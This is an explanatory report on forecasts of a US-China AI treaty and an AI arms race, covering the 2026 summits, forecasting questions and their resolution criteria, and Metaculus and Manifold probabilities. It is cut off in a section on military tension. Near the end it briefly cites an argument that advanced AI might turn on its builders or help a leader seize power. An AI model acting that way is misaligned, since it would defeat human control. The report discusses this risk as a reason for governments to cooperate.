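# Forecasting AI Treaties and a US-China AI Arms Race: How Each Changes the Odds of the Other

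## What the forecasts are about: AI arms races, AI agreements and the talks so far

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Each wants to outdo the other, but since 2023 their governments have also discussed how to prevent AI from causing harm that neither wants. Forecasters estimate the probability that the two countries will agree to limit AI and the probability that they will race each other to build it. Neither probability alone shows how an agreement would change the odds of a race, if at all.

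An agreement might make a race less likely by calming each government's fear that the other is about to pull ahead. It might make a race more likely if each suspects the other of cheating and works faster in secret, or if a limit on one kind of AI shifts money and talent to another. Or it might change nothing, because governments find it easiest to renounce things they never planned to do. The likely effect depends a good deal on what "race" and "agreement" mean, and people use both words loosely.

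### What counts as an AI arms race

An AI arms race is a competition in which each state speeds up its AI development, or its military use of AI, mainly because it fears the other's progress. Subsidising data centres for economic growth does not by itself put a government in an arms race, even if a rival is building them too. The useful test is whether a government would slow down if it knew its rival had. Observers cannot see this directly, so they have to infer it from what officials say and from policies, such as export controls, that make little sense without a rival.

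A clear example of this fear came in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had called for tighter regulation of the most advanced AI and argued that this would require cooperation between the two countries. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Donald Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while China's leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Both governments treated a proposal to slow down as a move in the race, though they later softened their tone.

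The term "AI arms race" is used for three kinds of competition. The first is commercial competition, in which companies compete for customers, engineers and chips. Most of it would continue even if the two governments were close allies, and it is part of an arms race only where a government intervenes because of its rival. The second is the race to build the most capable systems. The fear is that whoever first builds AI able to do most AI research will gain a lead that nobody can close, which makes even a short delay look dangerous. The third is military adoption, which means using AI in weapons, targeting, intelligence and cyber operations. A country whose AI is some way behind the most capable systems can still do this quickly.

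All three depend on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI), so American limits on chip sales to China affect all three. Diplomats can still treat them separately. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes an understanding on military AI that he insists has "nothing to do with competition". He also says that American laboratories must keep their lead, and that the H200, chipmaker Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remains the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. An agreement on military use can therefore coexist with an undiminished race for capability, so a forecaster who asks about "the race" needs to know which competition the question is about.

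### A ladder of agreements

"AI agreement" here means any understanding between governments about AI, from a hotline to a cap that inspectors can check, while "treaty" means only a binding agreement. The ladder below orders agreements by how much they constrain what a state does and how much they let the other side learn about it. Each rung has a Cold War counterpart.

| Rung | What the two sides do | Cold War counterpart |
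|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and hotline | Officials meet regularly, or can reach each other fast in a crisis | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
| Declared norm | Leaders state a rule of conduct, with no agreed way to check it | The 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev statement that a nuclear war cannot be won |
| Notification and transparency | Each side tells the other about tests, incidents or large training runs, on agreed terms | The 1988 agreement to give notice of ballistic missile launches |
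| Verified limit | Each side accepts a cap, for instance on the compute in one training run, and can check that the other keeps to it | The 1972 freeze on missile launchers, which satellites could count |
| Halt | Both sides stop some or all development of more capable systems | The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 |

Hotlines and advance notice are confidence-building measures that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. States that declare a norm promise restraint in how they use AI, but a government that breaks the norm in secret risks little. An agreement starts to affect the speed of development only when it includes a verified limit. A halt is the most demanding step, but without verification it is just a very ambitious declared norm.

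An agreement's legal form is separate from how much it commits the parties to do. Two governments could set up a modest hotline through a binding treaty, or observe a strict cap under an informal agreement. Forecasting questions vary in how formal and how substantive an agreement must be to count as "yes".

### Where the probabilities come from

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can register, enter a probability for a question and revise it as news comes in. The platform combines the entries into one probability. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. A price of 12 cents, for example, implies a chance of roughly 12%, though fees and having money tied up until the question closes can affect the price. Researchers, including those at the Forecasting Research Institute, also ask panels of experts for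 probabilities and reasons. In all three settings, written resolution criteria determine whether a question resolves as yes or no.

Once the outcome is known, the forecast can be scored. The most common score is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Metaculus instead bases its scores on a logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and so penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

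This kind of scoring is less informative for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI treaty a 1% chance by some date and another gives it 5%. If no treaty comes, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025, a tiny difference. It would take many comparable questions to show which forecaster has better judgment, and there have been few AI treaties. A good record on other subjects is some reason to trust a forecaster on this one, but it is indirect evidence.

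### The talks from 2023 to December 2026

On 1 November 2023, at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They accepted no obligations and stated no rule of conduct, so the declaration counts as dialogue, the lowest rung of the ladder. The meeting of American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 is on the same rung. It was the two governments' first set of talks devoted to AI, and it ended without a joint statement.

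On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In a memorandum the month before, the Biden administration had already prohibited the use of AI to get round its nuclear launch procedures, while China had until then resisted any public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The statement therefore restated existing US policy, but it added China's public agreement. The norm they declared covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and includes no way to check compliance.

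Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 produced little on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and a return visit by Xi in the autumn. Financial News' *U.S.-China Fact Sheet* (2026) led with farm purchases, a trade committee and the denuclearisation of North Korea. None of those headline results was an AI agreement of any kind, but the return visit provided an occasion for the AI talks.

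#### The Washington summit, September 2026

The AI talks grew out of the trade talks. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", at the eighth round of those consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That also explains why Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, speaks for Washington on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he had pressed for an AI incident channel in the meetings before the summit.

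Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), listed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used nearly the same wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, but it called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by" November, which allowed for an earlier meeting.

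"Super Intelligence" in the dialogue's name is the Trump administration's preferred term for all AI. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for hypothetical systems that far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. The White House maintained that both sides had agreed to use its term, Berkowitz reported, but the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout. Neither government's text contains any commitment about superintelligent systems.

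Both measures belong in the dialogue and hotline category, and the second was still only an intention at that point. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If the governments set those terms and made alerts obligatory, the channel would move up to the notification and transparency category. The Chinese ministry also recorded a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That would be another hotline-type measure, though not one specific to AI.

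The summit did not ease the competition. Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* that easing American export controls was one of Xi's main aims, but the two sides announced no such change. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

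#### The Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* reported that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He described the incident channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious events. A regular exchange of test methods would be a modest form of transparency, but Bessent was stating expectations before a meeting, so his remarks do not show that the two countries have reached that level.

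Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Reuters quotes him describing its scope in several ways that do not quite match. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In a third, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the other two might not. It is also unclear whether "involved" means that a person must approve each use of force or only that a person started the operation.

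The Chinese account gives even less detail. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua reports this as Xi's view of what the two countries should do, not as an agreement, and does not mention military AI. It says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that does not appear in Xinhua's account. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

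The Shenzhen understanding is best classified as a declared norm, though a weakly documented one. It is broader than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is one American official's description. Forecasters should hesitate to count it if their question requires a published text or confirmation from both governments.

The US tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed them among the things that could strain the new goodwill. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders disagreed about rules for AI.

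The public record up to early December does not show whether the dialogue session due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as pending, and noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel and what would follow an alert. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which could mean a separate session of officials or just an item on the leaders' agenda. Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting mentions no separate session. The two presidents have another chance to take up the dialogue at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

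## How the questions are worded and settled

If a platform had asked in January 2026 whether the United States and China would reach any agreement on AI that year, the September summit would have resolved the question as yes. The summit would not have counted if the question had required a treaty limiting AI. Most published forecasts of a "US-China AI deal" come from questions whose requirements fall between these two, so a probability is hard to interpret without the resolution criteria.

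### Five questions about an agreement

Three of the questions below come from Metaculus. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether the US and China will have signed such a treaty before 2030, 2035 or 2040. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) has almost the same wording but uses "be party to" as its verb. The third asks whether the two countries will reach an agreement before 2029 to limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day.

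The other two come from Manifold, where people bet play money on questions. Any user can write a question, and its writer normally decides the outcome. *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* is about official talks, which diplomats call "Track 1". *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is about a halt to work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Metaculus rows in the table follow each question's headline wording.

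| Question | Deadline | Legal force | Subject | Who must take part | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty "signed by" both | 2030, 2035, 2040 | A signed treaty | Control or monitoring of AI development | US and China | None specified |
| Both "party to" a treaty | 2030, 2035, 2040 | A treaty that binds both | Control or monitoring of AI development | US and China | None specified |
| Agreement to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | Any agreement | A limit on developing the most capable systems | US and China | None specified |
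| Shared safety benchmark | End of 2027 | A joint statement is enough | One specific set of safety tests or protocols | US and China, with cabinet-level backing | None |
| Moratorium | End of 2033 | Binding or enforced | A halt or strict cap on frontier AI | US, China, EU and UK, or a smaller coalition that coerces the rest | Real enforcement, for which inspections are one option |

Signing a treaty usually announces an intention to join it. A state becomes a party once it has consented to be bound, normally by ratifying, and the treaty is in force. The United States can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, so a "signed by" question about that treaty would have resolved yes long ago, while a "party to" question would still be open.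 Forecasters seem to notice the difference in wording. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page that lists both AI questions, at one point showed 26% for signature by 2030 and 16% for membership.

The word "treaty" can be ambiguous too, because American lawyers often reserve it for agreements that go to the Senate. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers was titled an "Interim Agreement", and both houses of Congress approved it by ordinary majorities. A similar deal on AI would be binding and so ought to count as a treaty, but somebody would probably dispute that.

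A treaty that only "monitors" AI development would count for both treaty questions, so a binding duty to report large training runs would be enough, even with no cap on their size. The 2029 question instead requires a limit, but any kind of agreement counts. If the two countries signed a reporting treaty in 2028, the "signed by" question would resolve yes and the 2029 question would resolve no. An informal promise to cap training runs would have the opposite result. Either event could happen without the other, so a forecaster can't assume that one must be less likely.

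The benchmark question, written by an automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions, has far more detailed criteria. The two governments must commit to a specific framework for measuring the risks of AI models. A promise to develop one together counts only if the document gives the framework's technical parameters, capability thresholds or named method. Recognising each other's separate standards doesn't count. Two separate statements can count as a joint one if they are nearly identical and appear within 24 hours of each other. The eligible American officials "include" the secretaries of state and commerce and the national security adviser, but the list omits the Treasury secretary, who has been the public face of the AI talks. A sensible reading would include him because he is a cabinet member.

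None of this would slow either country down, because they could adopt the same safety tests and then race to build the first system that passes them.

The moratorium question has the strictest criteria, but it can resolve yes without China's participation. Ordinarily, the United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt a halt or a strict cap, with real enforcement. Alternatively, a group such as an American-led coalition could adopt the moratorium without China, provided it puts diplomatic pressure on countries that stay out and credibly threatens escalation, which may include cyber or military measures. A forecast therefore combines the chance of a broad agreement with the chance of an ultimatum, possibly to China.

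### Testing the 2026 understandings

Nothing the two governments agreed to in 2026 would make any of the five questions resolve yes, though the September summit came closer on one of them than it might appear.

In September the US and China agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither is a treaty, so both treaty questions stay at no. There is a precedent for this. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as the most significant advance to come out of the AI talks, yet Metaculus settled the 2025 part of the "party to" question as no about six weeks later. Arguing that the incident channel "monitors" AI development would require at least a duty to report something, and the published texts contain none. The texts also set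 no limits, so they don't meet the terms of the 2029 question or the moratorium question.

The benchmark question would resolve no on the September statements, because neither side's AI passage mentions a safety test of any kind. The two near-identical passages did meet the question's formal requirements, appearing well within the 24-hour window. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) went online at 03:29 UTC on 26 September. By 11:16 UTC, ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, was citing the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

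The Shenzhen understanding in November more clearly fails to meet the criteria, because keeping humans involved in military decisions is a rule about using AI, while both treaty questions and the limit question are about developing it. The criteria for the moratorium expressly exclude a ban confined to autonomous weapons. This time the understanding also fails the benchmark question's requirement on form, because the two governments published no matching statements.

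The benchmark question is also the one the current talks could most easily resolve to yes. Bessent hoped the dialogue would lead to an exchange of methods for testing models. An exchange alone wouldn't count, but adopting one named protocol by the end of 2027 would, if the governments announced it in the required form. A limit is much further off, and some people don't want the dialogue to seek one. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. It objects that this would treat a risk-reduction dialogue like an arms control negotiation. The kind of dialogue Brookings prefers could succeed and the limit question could still resolve to no.

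Even a simple question, such as whether the AI dialogue would hold its next session by the end of November, can be hard to settle. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called that session a "round", which sounds like a meeting of officials, while The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) treated it as the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. The answer is a clear yes only on the Korea Times' reading, so a good question would have specified who had to attend.

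### What the race questions measure

An agreement at least produces a text or an announcement, but no formal event marks an arms race, so people who write questions about one have to choose something else to measure.

In June 2023, Metaculus' *Will there be discussion in mainstream media about an AI arms race* (2023) asked about coverage in March 2025, and the question resolved yes. It measures the popularity of a phrase, since even an article arguing that there was no arms race would presumably have counted. Talk of a race may help to cause one by persuading officials that the other side is already racing. But newspapers from almost any month could have led to a yes, so the question can't distinguish a fierce race from a mild one.

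Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* is a question about whether, before 2030, any state will commit or threaten an act of aggression against another explicitly because of the target's real or supposed advances in AI. It copies the criteria of a Metaculus question and resolves the same way. The definition of aggression comes from United Nations General Assembly Resolution 3314 (1974), whose examples include invasion, bombardment and blockade. A conditional threat ("do X or we will attack") counts if it comes from someone able to carry it out, such as a head of state or a military leader. Hints and purely hypothetical or defensive threats don't count.

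That definition excludes American chip controls, which are among the most visible acts of the rivalry so far, and sabotage that nobody admits to. The United States and China could therefore race intensely for years without the question resolving yes. A strike by one small country on another's data centre could resolve it yes, because the criteria don't require the attacker to be in an "AI capabilities race", even though the headline mentions one. The question is useful for estimating the chance of a disaster that a race might cause, but it is a poor measure of the race itself.

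Metaculus also runs a question series inspired by AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI starts to automate AI research and sets off an arms race between the United States and China. On the same themes, Metaculus asks how many months ahead American AI will be at the start of 2027, what percentage of AI computing performance will be in the United States a year later, and whether the US government will take control of an AI company or project before 2029. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* includes a line on whether the Chinese Communist Party will nationalise AI research.

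A lead measured in months shows which country is ahead but not whether either is speeding up. Shares and ratios are even less useful for detecting an arms race, because if both countries double their compute, as one would expect in a race, the ratio between them stays the same. *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment* (will_aldred and elifland, 2023) has the same problem and also leaves out government money. Government control is a better measure, because a state that feared its rival might well take over its own leading laboratories, though it might also do so to rescue a failing company or stop a dangerous project.

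### Better indicators

Most available indicators can show that states are speeding up, or that they are doing so because they fear each other, but not both.

Spending on compute is the easiest indicator to track, since companies report their investment and data centres are hard to hide. It shows how fast capacity is growing but reveals little about motive, since much of it is commercial. State funding for capacity that no customer has asked for would be better evidence of motive. Military budgets are more directly relevant, but governments often include AI in larger programmes without listing it separately, and China publishes little detail about its defence spending. For questions that no published figure can settle, *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list of proposed questions, suggests a "resolution council", a panel that gives its best judgment.

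Secrecy is another sign of a race, in which one would expect new classification rules, fewer published papers and limits on researchers' travel. But laboratories have good reason to guard their models against criminals anyway. Metaculus has a question on whether the United States will require cybersecurity around AI models before 2030, and a yes could reflect ordinary prudence. Cuts in safety testing matter more because they are the main way a race could cause an accident. If a government waived its own tests and cited the other country's progress, that would be strong evidence of a race, whereas a company skipping tests to launch before a competitor would show only that the market was competitive.

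Stated motives bear directly on the "because", and American officials have offered many. Trump has said that beating China is what mainly matters in the AI race, as Berkowitz reported, and Bessent told CNBC that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to Reuters. But officials can invoke a rival to win money for things they wanted anyway, and a measure based on speeches alone would be skewed toward whichever government talks more. The best evidence combines an action that commits substantial resources with an official explanation that names the rival, and it has to come from both countries.

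There is some precedent for building questions from such parts. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), researchers imagined worst-case scenarios, identified the trends that would have to converge to produce them, and then worked with Metaculus to write questions about those trends.

### A pair of questions for joint forecasting

To estimate the chance of an agreement and a race together, a forecaster needs two questions that cover the same period. The existing questions don't, because the limit question closes before 2029, the aggression question before 2030 and the moratorium question at the end of 2033.

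Some of the events also overlap. One Manifold question asks whether the AI safety community will achieve a "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027. Meeting any two of three conditions is enough for a yes, and one of the three is a formal agreement to limit AI. Comparing that forecast with the chance of an agreement would therefore partly compare the agreement with itself. A single announcement could also settle both the moratorium question and the aggression question as yes, if an American-led coalition adopted a moratorium and threatened to bomb Chinese data centres unless China complied.

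The treaty's own terms can also distort the race measure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal to prevent artificial superintelligence, would put potentially dangerous AI chips and chip manufacturing under international supervision and deny them to countries that don't join. Spending on chips would then fall because the treaty required it, even if each government feared the other as much as before. An index that counted chip export controls as a sign of racing would instead overstate the race, since the treaty would require controls against outsiders.

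The following pair avoids these problems. The 25% threshold is illustrative.

- *Agreement question.* From 1 January to 31 December 2030, will an agreement be in effect that caps or halts the training of AI above a stated threshold in both the United States and China, and that gives each side a named way to check the other? Both governments must have published or confirmed the same text. Its legal form does not matter, and other countries may take part.
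- *Race question.* Between the same dates, will each of the two governments either raise its spending on military AI by more than 25% over the previous year, after inflation, or shorten the testing it requires before its forces use an AI system? Each must also give the other's progress in AI as a reason, in a law, a budget document or a public statement by a minister or the head of state.

Both questions cover the same twelve months by design. If a race or an agreement at any time from 2027 to 2030 counted, a race in 2027 and an agreement that ended it in 2029 would both count as yes, and the answers would seem to show that the two existed at the same time.

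All four combinations of answers are possible. If a cap held in the data centres, both armed forces could still rush existing models into service, or they could leave their plans unchanged. Without a cap, the two governments could race, or companies could keep building larger systems for profit while neither government sped up its military programmes out of fear. If the treaty also limited military AI spending or testing, the race question would no longer be independent of it, and the platform should annul both questions.

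A panel named in advance would have to settle the race question, because nobody can look up China's military AI budget. The panel also needs a rule for missing evidence. Defaulting to no is simple, but it would make secretive governments appear not to be racing. Because the measure covers only the armed forces, it would miss a contest to train more capable systems with better algorithms on whatever compute the cap still allowed. Forecasters who worry most about that contest would need a third question.

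## How likely forecasters think an agreement and a race are

No forecasting platform seems to have posted the two questions just set out, so the probabilities have to come from loosely related ones. Several of these concern an agreement, and the forecasts for most of them imply that a limit on AI is unlikely in the next few years. There is no single probability for a race, only forecasts of things that a race would probably bring.

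### The chance of an agreement

In June 2026, 144 Metaculus forecasters collectively gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI. Most other estimates are higher and come from far fewer people. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who earlier wrote *AI 2027*, proposes a verified deal between the two countries to slow AI down. They put the chance of that plan, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

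| Question | Probability | Date | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | 9% | June 2026 | 144 Metaculus users |
| Treaty signed by both before 2030 | 35% | January 2025 | 19 Metaculus users |
| Treaty signed by both before 2030 | 26% | Later in 2025 | 26 Metaculus users |
| Both party to a treaty before 2030 | 20% | October 2024 | Metaculus users |
| Both party to a treaty before 2030 | 19% | July 2025 | Metaculus users |
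| Both party to a treaty before 2030 | 16% | 2025 | 22 Metaculus users |
| Moratorium by the end of 2033 | 23% | Undated | 9 Manifold traders |
| Shared safety benchmark by the end of 2027 | 25% | May 2026 | Nobody yet on Manifold |
| Plan A or something like it | 5–20% | July 2026 | The plan's authors |

In January 2025, forecasters gave a signed treaty a 35% chance before 2030 and a 59% chance before 2035. Later that year, they gave it 26% and 40%. These forecasts imply an even steeper fall in the chance of a treaty in the early 2030s if none had come by 2030. That chance roughly halved, from (59 − 35)/(100 − 35), or about 37%, to (40 − 26)/(100 − 26), or about 19%.

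The second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, may be part of the reason. But the crowd had also grown from 19 people to 26, and in a group this small a few newcomers can move the figure even if nobody changes their mind.

The forecast for both countries being party to a treaty changed much less. Joining a treaty almost always starts with signing it, so dividing 16% by 26% gives an implied chance of about 62% that a treaty signed before 2030 would also bind both countries by then. That seems high for an agreement that might need the Senate's consent, possibly within a year or two. The groups that answered the two questions only partly overlapped, and they may never have compared their answers.

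Manifold's 23% for a moratorium is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others. If, for illustration, the chance of any agreed limit were the same every month, a 9% chance over the 30.5 months from mid-June 2026 to the start of 2029 would grow to 1 − 0.91^(90.5/30.5), or about 24%, by the end of 2033. Manifold's figure is nearly as high, even though a moratorium with real enforcement is far more demanding.

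The 23% could be reasonable, because governments may grow more frightened as AI becomes more capable, which would make a limit more likely in the 2030s than it is now. The question can also resolve yes through an American-led coalition that doesn't include China. But only nine people had traded on it, in play money, so the price may be wrong. The 25% for a shared safety benchmark is even less informative, because nobody had traded on it and the figure was just the market's starting value.

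Forecasters think weaker forms of cooperation are more likely. In July 2026, 86 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* gave a 35% chance that such a body would be created with at least three members of the G7, a group of rich democracies. The 9% forecast has the same deadline, so the difference comes mainly from what the questions require. The new organisation doesn't have to include China or limit anything.

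### Whether the 2026 summits moved the numbers

The 9% estimate dates from June 2026, before the Washington and Shenzhen summits, and the treaty forecasts are even older, so none of them reflects what Trump and Xi agreed in the autumn.

Real-money markets don't provide the missing forecasts. Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* tracks a Polymarket contract on whether the Trump administration would announce a channel or dialogue on AI safety with China by 22 May 2026. Seven traders had exchanged a total of $72. Such an announcement came at the September summit, four months after the contract ended. There seems to have been no similar market for the September or November summit, or for an agreed limit by any date.

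On 10 October 2026, Polymarket showed a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training before the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic could pause without the involvement of the US or Chinese government, so that estimate has little bearing on the chance of a deal between them.

The September summit probably gave forecasters little reason to change their minds, because it went roughly as observers had expected. Shortly before the summit, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks possible. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) predicted little agreement. The summit's outcome, a dialogue and an incident channel, is consistent with both predictions.

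The Shenzhen meeting is harder to interpret. BigGo Finance reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, though they did not define the word. Leaders who are interested in superintelligence but not worried about it might want to build it first rather than limit it.

If the monthly chance of a limit were constant, the 9% forecast from mid-June would have fallen to 1 − 0.91^(25/30.5), or about 7%, by early December, because five and a half months had passed without a limit and the deadline was closer. A forecast still at 9% in December would mean that forecasters had become slightly more hopeful, so 7% is the baseline for judging whether the summits made a difference.

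### Why some forecasters go low and others higher

American politics is a common reason for pessimism. The key factors listed under Metaculus's international organisation question include American opposition to international oversight of AI and the views of David Sacks, a Trump adviser who opposes AI safety regulation. *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a former Trump administration official who told Politico, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI," and doubted there ever would be.

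There may also be little time to negotiate. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that his median estimate is that AI will take over all AI research and development by the end of 2028. If so, the two governments would have to negotiate a limit just as each came to believe that a small lead could be decisive. He expects a president to face the choice in 2028 or 2029, so a deal could come in time for Plan A but miss the 2029 deadline.

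The main argument for a higher number is that a disaster could force the two governments to cooperate. Some recent forecasts help show how strong that argument is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. An earlier survey wave covered security and geopolitics. The ninth, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophic risks.

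In that wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 16% by 2031, though the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products.

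Some disasters would not bring the governments together. Respondents thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems that use AI. An accident involving a military system could set the two countries against each other. If a third of all such disasters led to an agreed limit, for example, they would add about five percentage points to the chance of an agreement by 2031 and fewer by 2029. Smaller accidents and near misses might also frighten governments, but forecasters who expect a disaster to produce a deal still need to explain why it would happen so soon.

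Kokotajlo also thinks that both governments have selfish reasons to want a limit. He argues that advanced AI might turn on the people who built it or help a president take over the country, whereas a country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it. He compares the cooperation he has in mind to that of the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. The comparison works only if both governments come to see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy. Trump's description of such fears as a "sick conspiracy" suggests that his government did not yet see it that way by the autumn of 2026.

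A deal might instead start with one country's own rules. Kokotajlo now favours regulating AI in the United States first and then inviting China to match it. He argues that much of China's progress builds on American work, so slowing the United States would also slow China. On the LEAP panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) both gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

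But any one of those governments would be enough for a yes, and a government can restrict AI for reasons other than restraint. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A rule that keeps American AI away from foreigners could also be part of an effort to stay ahead of China.

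### The chance of a race

The Politico article that Goddard quotes states as fact that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. Forecasters may agree, since they have mostly asked about particular features of the competition rather than whether it is a race.

Forecasters expect the American lead in AI to be small. In June 2026, 49 Metaculus forecasters predicted that US AI would be about two months ahead of its competition on 1 January 2027. They estimated the lead at 1.97 months on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, 2.31 months on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and 1.85 months on a measure of top capabilities. On 18 May 2026, Polymarket traders gave a Chinese company an 8% chance of having the best model at the end of the year, according to Orrery's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* (2026).

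These forecasts are compatible, because a lead can be short and still be likely to last until December. But the length of the lead may matter more for an arms race. If the gap is two months, the government that is ahead will worry about losing its lead during even a brief pause, and the one behind can hope to catch up.

Government control of AI companies would be a more direct sign of a race. In June 2026, 111 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 23% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. That is more than twice the chance they gave to an agreed limit by the same date. The government could have motives other than fear of China, so the chance of a takeover that signals a race must be below 23%. In 2025, 93 people on Metaculus gave a 12% chance that the group that develops the first AGI would be part of a government project.

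#### Military tension and AI in nuclear command

The Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus began a joint project in 2022 to judge whether confidence-building measures between nuclear powers would succeed, but its first phase dealt with the dangers those measures might reduce. Metaculus gave the questions to its Pro Forecasters, who come from the most accurate 2% of its users, and published their median answers in September 2022.

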